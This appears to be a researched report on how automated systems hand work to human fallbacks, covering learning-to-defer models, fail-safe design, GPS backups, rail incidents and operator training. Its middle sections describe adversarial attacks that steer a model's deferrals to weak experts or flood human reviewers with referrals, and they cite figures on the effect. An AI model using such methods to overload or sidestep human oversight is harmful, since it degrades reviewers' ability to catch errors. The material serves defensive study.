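Developers estimate *e* from the expert's past decisions. Most methods then treat it as fixed, as Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. The rule therefore assumes that the expert performs as well now as when making those decisions.

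### What happens when the old figures are wrong

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day. The model gets 1% of the 700 easy ones wrong, 8% of the 200 doubtful ones and 30% of the 100 hard ones. A radiologist gets 5% wrong in every group, and consulting one counts as one hundredth as bad as a mistake. The model should then defer to the radiologist whenever its error rate is above 6%, so it hands over the 300 doubtful and hard scans.

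Now suppose the radiologist gets worse. Fatigue might raise the error rate to 12% at 300 scans a day but leave it at 5% at 100. Or the radiologist might be out of practice, as the Polish endoscopists may have been, and misread 10% of scans however few there are.

| Radiologist's error rate | Scans passed on | Mistakes per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 22 | 25 |
| 5% | 100 | 28 | 29 |
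| 12%, from the workload | 300 | 43 | 46 |
| 10%, from lack of practice | 300 | 37 | 40 |
| 10%, from lack of practice | 100 | 33 | 34 |

With the old figures, passing 300 scans to the radiologist is best. If the workload or lack of practice has made the radiologist worse, passing on only the 100 hard ones is better. A rule still based on the old figures would then send the radiologist 200 scans too many.

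The number of scans the model passes on should also depend on how much time the radiologist has. If each scan takes 90 seconds, 300 scans take seven and a half hours. A radiologist who has only four hours can read 160, so the old rule leaves 140 scans unread every day. The model should give the radiologist the hard scans and no more than 60 of the doubtful ones.

An adversary could do harm without changing any of the model's answers. Suppose the hospital has adopted the better rule for a radiologist who tires, so the model passes 100 scans to the radiologist and there are 28 mistakes a day. An adversary then makes the model pass on 200 of the easy scans as well. The radiologist now reads 300 scans and gets 12% of them wrong. That adds 24 mistakes on the 200 easy scans, where the model would have made two. The radiologist also makes 12 mistakes on the hard scans instead of five, although the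 adversary did nothing to those scans. The total rises from 28 to 57.

### Rules that allow for a tired or busy expert

People's accuracy can change considerably within a morning. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop-based study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of the cases without cancer in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, a difference of 110 false alarms per 1,000 such cases.

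Mou and colleagues trained a deferral rule that allows for such changes, and tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who got worse over each working day. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.792 with a fixed rule and 0.837 with the adaptive one at ranking scans with a medical finding above scans without one. The fixed rule deferred at an almost constant rate, while the adaptive rule sent the simulated radiologist fewer scans as they tired. The researchers had exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a real hospital would probably gain less.

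They also replayed the answers that three real people had given when labelling small photographs. The adaptive rule raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

In simulations with the same three people's accuracy curves, most of the gain came from learning when each person's accuracy usually fell. Removing all feedback on whether the expert had been right lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. A learned pattern would be less useful in an attack, because an adversary can create extra work at any hour. The system would then depend on feedback, which it gets only for cases it has passed to the expert. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when the expert has recovered. They also warn that a model that takes over more cases reduces human oversight, which is harmful if the model is making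 the mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues make the expert's accuracy depend on how many cases the model has already passed on. In their simulation, people's accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls, so each deferral affects how accurately they handle later cases. Their training method keeps the average share of deferred cases within set limits, but it doesn't cap the share on any particular day, and the share could rise if an adversary changed the mix of cases.

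Other researchers have studied queues for human review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that platforms often use fixed thresholds to decide which posts people review, and that congestion delays those reviews. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a penalty for every case waiting for an expert. The best threshold then depends on the backlog, because a case worth sending to an idle expert may not be worth adding to a long queue. Once the queue is full, the system has to use the model's answer, even if that answer is doubtful.

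Saketos and colleagues prove that their method comes close to the best possible rule over time, but the proof assumes that experts are always right and that cases arrive at random from an unchanging mix. The queue matters most when an adversary sends a flood of doubtful cases, and such a flood breaks the second assumption, so the guarantee does not apply.

### Sending cases to the wrong expert

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) present *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* as the first comprehensive analysis of deferral under attack. They tested a system in which one model and three simulated experts sorted small photographs into 100 categories. Two of the experts were good at many categories and one was good at only a few. The attack changed who answered each case without changing anyone's answers. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%, and to 13.4% when the attack steered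 cases to the weak expert.

A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025), studied systems that learn to answer and to defer at the same time, so an attack can affect both. The steered attack in this paper aimed at a randomly chosen target, which could be a wrong answer or an expert. In both papers, the researchers also trained a defended version.

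| Images | System | Accuracy with no attack | General attack | Steered attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 categories | Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| | Defended | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| Photographs, 10 categories | Standard | 82.7% | 27.5% | 19.8% |
| | Defended | 75.6% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| Skin conditions, 7 categories | Standard | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.1% |
| | Defended | 81.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% |

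The defences make the system much more accurate under attack but less accurate the rest of the time. With 100 categories, the defended system loses 5.8 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary cases and gains 32.6 under the general attack, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if the attack affects more than about 15% of cases (5.8/38.4). For the skin images, the threshold is about 4%. A hospital that expects attacks to be rare might reasonably decline the defence for photographs like these but accept it for skin images. But the average over a year is a poor basis for the decision if an attack could come on the worst possible day.

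Both defences come with a mathematical guarantee called consistency. Directly computing the best rule under attack is too hard, so the researchers train on an easier substitute. Consistency means that, under certain assumptions about the kind of model, a system that does as well as possible on the substitute also does as well as possible on the original problem. It does not ensure any particular accuracy, and the defended system with 100 categories still gets half its cases wrong under the general attack.

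The guarantee also assumes that the cost of using each expert does not depend on how many cases that expert receives. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption, but their experiments have no adversary, so neither group's experiments measure an attack that worsens an expert's performance by sending that expert more cases.

An adversary might redirect cases for money. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a specialist who earns a fee for each case and has a partner who steers cases to them. Patients might not be harmed if the specialist is good, but the hospital would pay for consultations it did not need.

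### Sending too many cases

The main results in those two papers are accuracies, which do not show how much extra work people would get. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured this directly for an AI agent that schedules maintenance. The agent uses sensor readings to estimate how long a machine will last. A separate monitor checks whether each estimate is physically plausible, given that wear does not reverse, and refers implausible ones to a human planner.

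On NASA's jet engine data, the monitor referred about 3% of normal readings to people. When an adversary tried to trigger as many referrals as possible, the figure rose to 96%. The monitor still kept the agent from taking any wrong action, but planners who normally check about 3% of cases would suddenly have to check nearly all of them. A monitor that blocked doubtful decisions without telling anyone would avoid this, but the researchers argue that no factory could use it, because uncertain decisions still have to be resolved.

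They did not test a defence against forced referrals, but they noted that such an attack is conspicuous because it pushes the referral rate far above normal across many machines. They suggest developing an alarm based on this rate and limiting how many referrals each machine can generate. A few misdirected cases would be much harder to spot, because they would hardly change the total.

A cautious model can make it easier for an attacker to overload whoever reviews the cases it passes on. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested fast models that screen web traffic and pass suspicious requests to a slower second tier. One model correctly passed on 98% of attacks, but it also passed on nearly all harmless requests of a certain type. Enough of those requests could overload the second tier, whether it consisted of people or slower software.

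Lorenz and Kwiatkowska had already warned about this weakness in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021). They studied tools that check whether an adversary could have changed a model's answer, so that a fallback can take over when the answer is not trustworthy. An adversary, they showed, can trigger the fallback on purpose and shift most of the work onto it. This is the first of the four conditions for an attack on the handover.

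These are all laboratory results, and the overload of Waymo's staff in San Francisco was an accident. It is unclear whether an adversary has ever flooded human reviewers by making a deployed model defer too many cases. Such an attack might be hard to recognise. Staff at the Polish power plant blamed a contractor for a much more dramatic incident, and reviewers would see only an unusually busy day.

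### False alarms

A false alarm also wastes people's attention, and it may change how they respond to the next alarm. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an experiment in which researchers caused many false alarms in software that watches industrial networks for intruders, without disturbing the industrial process itself. Cary and Cebul expect that operators would respond by making the software less sensitive or ignoring it, and that an attacker could then exploit their inattention.

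The experiment they describe showed that an adversary can cause the alarms, but the operators' reaction is a prediction. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) has the same limitation. It showed that simulated robots could be made to call for a human operator unnecessarily, and it warns of a "cry-wolf" effect, but it tested only the robots' software. The pilots in the A320 simulator are better evidence about people, since most turned down a collision-avoidance system that kept giving false alerts.

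Cary and Cebul also mention the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where many alarms sounded at once and made it harder for operators to understand what was happening. The predicted attack is somewhat different because it relies on people having learned over time that alarms mean nothing, whereas the operators had too much to take in during a real emergency.

Too many alarms can hide a real one even if people stay fully alert. Suppose an operator has time to investigate 50 alarms a day and normally gets 40, one of which is real. The operator will investigate all 40 and find it. If an adversary adds 360 false alarms that look the same, the operator can investigate only 50 of 400, and the chance of finding the real one falls to one in eight. Making the software less sensitive would shorten the list, but it might also remove the real alarm. More practice would help only if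 it made the operator much faster at investigating alarms or better at choosing which ones to check.

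## How can a system fail without dropping everything on a person?

An operator with time to check 50 alarms cannot check 400, however much they practise. Designers can reduce the work that reaches a person by deciding in advance what the system will do when part of it stops working.

A *fail-safe* system goes to a harmless state, usually a stop, when something breaks. A *fail-operational* system keeps doing its whole job because another part takes over from the broken one. With *graceful degradation*, a system gives up functions in steps and stays safe at each step. SEBoK's *System Resilience*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, defines graceful degradation more loosely, as the ability to move to "desirable states when damaged".

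### One van, three designs

Suppose an automated van is driving on a motorway at 100 km/h when it loses a sensor that covers the next 100 metres of road. A camera still covers the first 40 metres.

| Design | What the van does | What it needs | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Pulls onto the hard shoulder and stops | Enough working equipment to get there | Retrieve the van |
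| Fail-operational | Drives on at 100 km/h with a second long-range sensor | A sensor that the same fault has not affected | Arrange a repair later |
| Graceful degradation | Slows down, leaves at the next exit and continues on slower roads | Rules for driving with less information | Perhaps decide whether the trip should continue |

The van must always be able to stop within the distance it can see. If it begins to brake after *t* seconds and slows by *a* metres per second every second, its speed *v* is low enough when

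*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

is no more than that distance. With half a second to react and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the van can safely drive at up to 105 km/h when it sees 100 metres and at up to 64 km/h when it sees 40. Slowing from 100 to 60 km/h takes about 2.7 seconds, including the reaction time. An average driver needs about that long just to make a first input after a takeover request.

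### Measures against each condition

An attack on the handover depends on four conditions: the adversary can trigger the fallback, the person does worse than the machine, there is too little time or there are too few people, and the errors matter. Each of the main design measures weakens at least one of these conditions.

A backup makes the fallback harder to trigger if it is unlikely to fail from the same cause as the main system. Suppose a van has two sensors, and each fails on one trip in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will fail on one trip in a million. But if one failure in ten comes from something that disables both, such as thick fog, the van loses both on about one trip in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A third sensor of the same type would hardly help, but one of a different type would, and an adversary would then have to interfere with two kinds of equipment at once.

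Checking that the reason for a handover is genuine also makes the fallback harder to trigger. According to the FAA (2026), US space policy requires a strategy for authenticating satellite navigation signals so that receivers can detect false ones. Authentication would stop an adversary from deceiving a receiver, but not from jamming it, because jamming blocks the genuine signal. A receiver that rejects a false position also needs another source for the true one.

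A gradual transfer of control gives the person more time. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, put 32 people aged 22 to 34 in a simulator, where they followed another car along a misty city road. The automation drove first and then failed. In some drives it handed over completely, and in others it kept supplying half of the steering and pedal inputs. The car in front then braked as hard as it could, one second after the takeover request in the ordinary case and at the same moment as the request in the urgent case.

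Zhou and colleagues measured how close each driver came to a crash by the smallest time to collision, which is the number of seconds until the cars would have hit each other if neither changed speed. Shared control significantly increased this time in both cases. In the urgent case, it rose by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 drivers, changed little for five and fell by more than 0.2 seconds for one. Shared control did not significantly improve two other measures, one of how long drivers were in danger and one of how severe the danger was.

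Drivers generally braked later when they shared control, perhaps because they expected the car to help. Several crashed in the urgent case. Since only one driver's margin shrank noticeably, most of those who crashed had probably almost crashed when they had sole control too. The driver who did worse also reported a much heavier workload. Zhou and colleagues recommend training people to share control.

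The experiment is weaker evidence about attacks, because the car's half of the driving never became unreliable. Zhou and colleagues based that half on recordings of an experienced driver, so it kept working even when a sensor had supposedly failed. An adversary who corrupted a real car's sensors might also influence the car's half of the steering. Shared control therefore suits a car that has lost some abilities but whose remaining ones are still reliable.

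Displays can help the person perform better by showing what has stopped working and what they can still trust. The pilots whom Gontar and colleagues warned of a cyberattack wanted this information and did not get it. Without GPS, a light aircraft loses satellite navigation, the position it broadcasts to others, and the pilot's position on a tablet. In a larger aircraft, the terrain warning, satellite communications and clocks may have problems too, according to the FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025). A crew should not have to remember all this during an emergency. But the display must draw on a source the attack has not reached, or it may wrongly show that everything is fine.

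Local manual controls that work without the network limit how much control an attack can take away from the staff. Ukrainian crews could close breakers by hand because the breakers had such controls. Simple automatic controls on site, like those that keep a water tank full, also give the staff more time to respond. A control panel next to a pump still depends on the network if it has to check the user's password with a distant server. Local controls also create a security risk, because anyone who gets into the building can use them.

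Limiting how many units can fail together prevents a shortage of people to take over. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes a failure without such a limit. On 17 March 2022, electronic traffic control systems failed in 13 of the Polish network's 23 regional departments. Nineteen control centres stopped working, 457 trains did not run and another 1,328 were late, often by more than two hours.

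A company can divide its equipment into groups that do not share servers, and update the software of one group at a time. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis depend on a single server that fails once a year. If the company divides them among ten servers that each fail once a year, each car will still stop once a year, but usually only 100 will stop at a time, which the staff may be able to handle. Separate servers help much less against an adversary if all ten have the same flaw.

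### A backup for satellite navigation

The US keeps a network of ground radio beacons as an independent backup to satellite navigation. Aircraft use the signal from a beacon, called a VOR (very high frequency omnidirectional range), to work out their direction from it, and pilots once navigated by flying from one beacon to the next. As aircraft moved to satellite navigation, the FAA decided to remove some beacons and keep the rest as the Minimum Operational Network.

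The beacon network lets a crew that has lost GPS either fly on through the affected area or land. The FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016) set two main targets for the 48 contiguous states. Pilots should be able to receive a beacon at 5,000 feet above the ground or higher, and they should always be within 100 nautical miles of an airport where they can land without GPS or radar. A light aircraft flying at 120 knots covers that distance in 50 minutes, so the crew has some time to deal with the problem.

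As of July 2025, the FAA planned to keep 594 beacons and remove 302. It had already removed 200 of those. It can manage with fewer because it is expanding the area in which pilots may rely on each one. At 5,000 feet, the radius grows from 40 to 70 nautical miles, which roughly triples the area.

Flying, a magazine for pilots, cited FAA reports that more than 95% of the beacons were past their economic service life and would cost $1 billion to replace. There were nearly 1,000 beacons at the time, which works out to about $1 million each. At that rate, removing 302 saves roughly $300 million in replacements, and eventually replacing the other 594 would cost about $600 million. These rough figures date from early in the programme and exclude maintenance.

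Pilots have longer flights when they have to use the smaller network. *The GPS backup*, published by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes a 2012 document in which the FAA expected routes between the beacons to be "circuitous" and described safe landing as the network's main purpose. This is graceful degradation on a national scale, since traffic becomes less efficient but aircraft can still land.

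As another backup, many airliners can work out their position from the distances to two ground stations, with help from onboard motion sensors. This coverage had gaps too, and the FAA plans to finish 126 new stations by 2035, of which 17 had opened by July 2025. The agency is also keeping its radars so that controllers can still follow aircraft that no longer broadcast a reliable position, and arranging a separate source of accurate time through telecommunications services (FAA (2024)).

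The beacons do not stop anyone from jamming GPS, and they help only pilots who can use them. US rules let some light aircraft fly without other navigation equipment if their GPS receivers use the FAA's correction signals. Nearly all the 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested could fly to a beacon, but the pilots then lost track of where they were in the procedure. The FAA urges pilots to practise beacon approaches and adds, "Don't load the VOR approach into your GPS!!" A pilot who did that would be practising with the system the beacons are meant to replace.

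Coverage also has gaps. The FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, in its pilot manual, describes nearly continuous coverage at 5,000 feet outside the western mountains, although the FAA has kept most of the beacons there. AOPA's *NextGen won't eliminate VOR navigation altogether* warns that pilots in some rural western areas may have to fly more than 100 nautical miles to a suitable airport. Niles (2026), who works on the beacon programme, proposed showing pilots and controllers the gaps in coverage.

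The FAA planned to close the programme in July 2026 but keep maintaining the beacons. It also wants fewer instrument landing systems at small airports where most aircraft can land with satellite guidance. That is a sensible saving in normal conditions, but it leaves pilots with fewer places to land when GPS fails.

### When the fallback is a stop

If the system falls back to a safe stop, nobody has to take control of a moving vehicle, so it does not matter whether the operator is out of practice. Someone may still have to decide when the vehicle can move again, but they usually have more than a few seconds to do so. However, a stop may be enough for an adversary who wants disruption.

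In August 2023, unauthorised people repeatedly sent a radio signal that triggers emergency stops on trains in Poland. The signals delayed more than 20 services in the north-west on one Friday night, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 trains stopped or ran late in at least four regions over the weekend. The following Tuesday, false signals stopped 25 passenger trains, delaying them by an average of seven minutes (TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*).

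The network's operator said passengers were never in danger. Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, and prosecutors charged both. Unauthorised stop signals had already caused disruption between 2020 and 2023, according to Zubrzycka-Wasil's account of a state audit.

The Tuesday delays add up to just under three hours across all 25 trains, far less than the March 2022 failure caused. The stop worked as a fail-safe design should, and the trains were soon moving again. An attacker with better timing could do more harm, for example by delaying trains during an evacuation.

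An emergency stop has to be easy to trigger, because someone who sees a car stuck on the track may have only seconds and may be using damaged equipment. Any check on who is asking could block a genuine request. Suppose that a check blocks all *F* false stops in a year, but also a share *q* of the *R* genuine ones. If a false stop costs *d* and a failure to stop in an emergency costs *h*, the check is worthwhile when

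*F* × *d* is greater than *q* × *R* × *h*.

Suppose a false stop costs €5,000, a missed emergency costs €20 million, and there are 100 genuine stops a year. A check that blocks one genuine request in 1,000 costs €2 million a year on average, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 400 false stops a year. If it blocks only one in 100,000, it is worthwhile if it prevents more than four. The railway can therefore look for a check that almost never blocks a genuine request. It can also leave the stop easy to trigger and make false stops cheaper by halting only nearby trains and restarting them quickly.

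### Stretching when events exceed the design

Designers can plan these measures only for problems they foresee. David Woods, an engineering researcher at Ohio State University, studies how organisations deal with surprises. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it past its limits. The opposite is *graceful extensibility*, the ability to stretch beyond those limits by finding new resources and ways of working. One of his examples is an emergency department that changes how it works to treat the victims of a mass casualty event.

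Graceful degradation follows steps a designer planned, whereas graceful extensibility usually depends on people improvising, as Hydro's workers did when they searched wastepaper baskets for customer information.

Woods describes three ways organisations fail to adapt. They may run out of capacity when problems multiply, as Waymo's remote agents did in San Francisco. Different groups may work at cross-purposes, each doing its own job well while making another's harder. Or people may stick to an approach that no longer fits, for example by hurrying to restore power after an attack as they would after a storm.

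Woods also argues that systems are usually more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, because staff keep making up for the weaknesses. Managers who do not see this may cut the spare capacity that staff need to do so, such as remote agents who are idle most evenings.

Graceful extensibility is hard to measure. Woods proposes measuring the risk of *saturation*, the point at which demands use up all of a system's capacity to respond. In the earlier invented example, robotaxi agents received 50 requests a minute and could clear 140, so they were using about 36% of their capacity. But nobody knows how many requests an unprecedented event would bring. The percentage also does not show whether the company could find more agents or invent a quicker way to help the cars, and Woods cares most about that ability to adapt.

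Woods's evidence comes mainly from case studies of organisations that coped or failed. These studies can explain what people did, but their reasoning may be circular if researchers infer that an organisation was extensible from the fact that it survived.

Resilience research more broadly has the same difficulty. Vert and Sharpanskykh (2026), in *The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, found 484 descriptions of resilience in 88 review articles. They conclude that researchers cannot agree on how to measure or improve resilience if they do not agree on what it is. They also think that many of the descriptions are complementary, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Even so, a regulator can require an airport within 100 nautical miles much more easily than a minimum amount of graceful extensibility.

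### Should a person be the fallback at all?

If a car never hands control to its driver, an adversary cannot exploit the driver's lack of practice. The case for removing the human fallback is strongest when there are only seconds to act, because drivers often take longer than that to understand what has happened. Relying on a driver may also make the car less safe if the manufacturer leaves out a second sensor because it assumes a person will step in.

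The argument for keeping people is that some failures are ones nobody planned for. Surfing Complexity's *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a blog post about Woods's work, points out that operators then have to improvise, and that if they do it well, the system works in a situation it was never designed for. A machine can follow a plan for losing a sensor, but it probably has no plan for an attack that its designers did not imagine.

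Which case is better depends largely on whether stopping is safe and how much time there is.

| System | Is stopping safe? | Time to act | Most suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a motorway | Usually, away from traffic | Seconds | The car |
| Train approaching an obstacle | Usually | Seconds | An automatic stop, then a person to restart |
| Robotaxi fleet | For one car, but many can block a city | Seconds to minutes | The cars, with people for unusual cases |
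| Airliner in flight | No | Seconds to about an hour | The crew, with independent instruments |
| Hospital | No, patients still need care | Minutes to hours | Staff, with working paper systems |
| Power grid | No, a stop is a blackout | Hours | Field crews, with automatic protection |

Removing the person makes sense if the machine can reach a harmless state by itself, even after an attack, and if many machines can do so at once without causing serious harm. Robotaxis do not yet clearly meet the second requirement, since stopped cars in San Francisco delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Keeping the person makes sense if stopping would cause harm, the person has time to think, and the equipment still works by hand.

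Most systems can act automatically where a person would be too slow and leave the decisions that may need judgement to people. A relay disconnects a faulty power line faster than any person could, and a crew later decides whether it is safe to reconnect it. The company still has to pay people who are rarely needed, and it may be tempted to cut them after several quiet years. That decision is hard to reverse quickly, as Hydro found with the machines that none of its employees had ever run by hand.

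## Can practice keep people ready to take over?

A company that relies on people as its fallback has to keep them able to perform the manual task itself, such as closing a breaker or charting on paper. They also need to be able to recognise when the automation is wrong or somebody has tampered with it, and to work with colleagues without the usual telephones, screens and email.

Practicing one of these skills does little for the others. Ukraine's crews could work the breakers, but the flood of calls made it harder to find out where the power was off. The pilots in the 747 experiment flew well by hand but lost track of the procedure. For pilots like them, flying an arrival without the flight management computer would probably be more useful practice than another hand-flown landing.

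### Faults that come back

Most training covers faults with a known cause and remedy. *Exercise planner*, which Havtil (the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority) published for oil and gas companies, shows how that training can mislead people. In its scenario, staff notice a small irregularity in a control system and attribute it to chance. Similar irregularities follow, and then an error appears in a critical unit. Staff replace the unit, but the irregularities soon return. Later they reinstall the software on an engineering computer and reconnect it, but the system still malfunctions.

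Everyone in the scenario has taken the steps that would make sense for a worn part. The exercise leader asks them what level of irregularity they consider normal, who is responsible, and how they would check that the control systems are working properly. These questions would not come up in a drill that ended when someone replaced the faulty unit.

Suppose that one fault in 1,000 is deliberate, and that after a repair, ordinary faults return 2% of the time and deliberate ones 90% of the time. The chance that a fault is deliberate is about 4% after it first returns and about two in three after it returns again. A company could therefore tell its staff to repair a fault as usual the first time it returns and call in the security team the second time. The real chance after two returns would be lower, because some ordinary faults, such as undiscovered bad wiring, also return every time.

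Drills for known faults are still useful, as they were for the A320 crews whose flight computer froze. But people can rehearse a response so well that they carry it out without checking whether it is safe this time. Trainers can build a pause for that check into the drill, and they can vary the fault and its timing. The variation also gives trainees practice in noticing a fault, which they don't get when they know that a session will include an engine failure.

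### Eight controllers in Malmö

In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (2026), Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues tested whether half a day of training helps air traffic controllers spot false information on their screens. Eight experienced Swedish controllers each did three 25-minute runs in a simulator, the first only to get used to it. Before the second run they had a short briefing on six types of attack, and before the third they watched an animated video showing what the attacks would look like. In some attacks, aircraft ignored instructions, reported false heights or appeared twice. The software chose the attacks at random, so no two runs were the same.

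Controllers earned up to 100 points for identifying an attack correctly and lost 100 for answering wrongly or not answering within eight minutes. The researchers adjusted the points for how hard each type of attack was to detect, then divided the total by the number of attacks.

| | Second run, after the briefing | Third run, after the video |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −391 | −199 |
| Worst score | −698 | −347 |
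| Best score | −192 | −8 |
| Confidence in identifying affected aircraft (0 to 4) | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 44 | 35 |

Seven of the eight improved, and the rise in the average score was statistically significant. The changes in confidence and workload were not.

Even the best score was below zero. Under these rules, a controller who missed every attack could not score worse than −100, so averages of −391 and −199 suggest that the controllers made several wrong reports for each attack, either suspecting genuine aircraft or choosing the wrong label. Suspecting a genuine aircraft is the more dangerous mistake, because a controller who dismisses it as fake may steer another aircraft into its path. The training seems to have reduced wrong reports, but not to an acceptable level for real work.

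The study had no comparison group, and Hagl and colleagues say the gain could come from the video, repeated practice or both. Some of it may also be regression to the mean, because several of the controllers who did worst in the second run improved most. The third run was on the same day as the training, so the result does not show what the controllers would remember six months later. The score also did not measure how well they kept directing traffic while they looked for attacks.

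Attacks were also very common in the experiment. Each aircraft already on the screen had a 30% chance of being affected, and each new arrival had a 40% chance. One controller said it is hard to stay vigilant at work for something that almost never happens. The experiment did not test that kind of vigilance, and more hours in a simulator with frequent attacks might not improve it.

### Approval is not performance

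Seven of the eight controllers had improved, but three of the eight somewhat disagreed that the training had made them more aware of threats or better at responding to them. All eight agreed, at least somewhat, that simulator data could help refine training. Their opinions are useful for improving the course, for instance by replacing typed instructions with radio, but they are a poor measure of what anyone learned.

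The same problem affects much larger exercises. The North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre runs GridEx, in which companies rehearse a combined cyber and physical attack every two years. After the 2017 exercise, NERC, the corporation responsible for the grid's reliability, reported that 97% of survey respondents thought it had met their expectations well or very well. But 22% said it had given utilities no effective opportunity to practise their plans for external communications. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% were satisfied with the exercise even though they thought it had not properly tested external communications, one of the things utilities would need most in an attack.

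Communications have remained a weak point. HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks* reports that participants in 2021 found them "severely strained", to a degree that could "essentially halt the grid restoration process". In its summary of the November 2025 exercise, reposted in ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, NERC again recommends better communication between the organisations that would coordinate a large emergency. This shows that a weakness is much easier to discover than to remove, but not that the exercises fail, since the organisers may have made the scenarios harder each time.

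An exercise could measure performance directly. A hospital might have half its wards practise working on paper. Some months later, it could run a surprise drill and time how long an urgent test result takes to reach a nurse on each ward. If the practised wards were no faster, the hospital would know it needed more fax machines or runners rather than more practice.

### What is compulsory and what is advice

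| Source | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian petroleum regulations | Training and drills that keep staff able to handle disturbances and accidents | Compulsory |
| North American grid security standards | A test of the plan for responding to incidents, every 15 or 36 months depending on the standard | Compulsory |
| GridEx | A rehearsal of response and recovery | Optional |
| Australian guidance, 2025 | The ability to run vital systems in isolation for three months | Advice |
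| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology, 2025 | Manual skills, and a way to work without the AI | Advice |
| Joint guidance on isolation, 2026 | A tested plan for disconnecting vital systems | Advice |

Even the compulsory rules do not guarantee that anyone practises on the equipment. Havtil audited companies in the Norwegian petroleum industry and found that they did little or no training on the security of their industrial control systems, despite the regulations. In North America, a utility can meet the testing requirement by having staff talk through a ready-made slide presentation. In *GridEx VIII*, Graham, the security chief of an electricity cooperative, recommends this version to utilities that are short of staff or new to the exercise. It's a sensible way to start and helps people learn their roles, but it doesn't show whether a crew can close a breaker in the dark.

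The American Public Power Association counted more than 370 organisations taking part in the exercise in 2025, 48% more than in 2023.

### Keeping skills when AI does the work

In December 2025, nine security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Europe, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published joint advice on AI in the systems that run power plants, waterworks and factories. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It also warns that staff may misread the AI's output.

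The agencies recommend teaching operators to check the AI against something independent, such as a temperature or vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. An operator who checks a pump that the AI reports as healthy, and feels it shaking, is practising recognising AI errors during an ordinary shift. The agencies also want staff to know what to do if the AI is wrong.

For equipment, they advise companies to set limits in advance at which a process stops using AI, and to plan how to bypass or replace it. The process can then return to manual work or to traditional automation. The choice affects staffing because a simple controller that keeps a tank full, unlike manual work, doesn't depend on people staying in practice. They also suggest that buyers ask suppliers whether a device can work without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can switch off its AI features.

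The agencies also see human involvement in decisions as a form of training, because it keeps people practised for an emergency. This could be cheaper than drills, but only if people actually make the decisions. An operator who approves every recommendation without looking at the gauges isn't practising how to decide, and the experiments on overreliance suggest that many operators would end up doing this.

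### Three months without the network

Governments have also begun to ask companies to prepare for a handover that the companies start themselves. In *isolation*, a company keeps running after disconnecting its vital systems from all other networks so that an intruder cannot reach them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) advises operators of essential services to be able to run this way for three months. Staff will have to do by hand most of the work that normally passes automatically between the isolated network and others.

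The United States followed in May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA wants companies to be able to operate in isolation "for weeks to months" and to practise switching to manual systems in case isolation fails. The agency tells them to assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to their equipment. The American Hospital Association (2026) passed the advice on to its members. CISA has begun pilot assessments of individual companies, but the regional offices meant to support this work have lost many staff.

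A company can only use isolation if it can keep operating afterwards. The Australian guidance cites the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline in the United States. Attackers breached the company's office computers, and the company itself shut down 8,850 km of pipeline as a precaution. The East Coast had fuel shortages for a week.

More detailed advice came in July 2026 with Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with American and other partners. It includes an example of a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in five steps:

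1. Stop people who work from home from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop staff on site from reaching them remotely.
3. Cut every link between the control systems and the office network.
4. Cut the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. Cut everything else.

Staff take on manual work gradually, at times the company chooses, which is much easier than taking it all on at a time an attacker chooses. The company should agree in advance what will trigger each step, because otherwise an alarming rumour might be enough to make it give up its automation.

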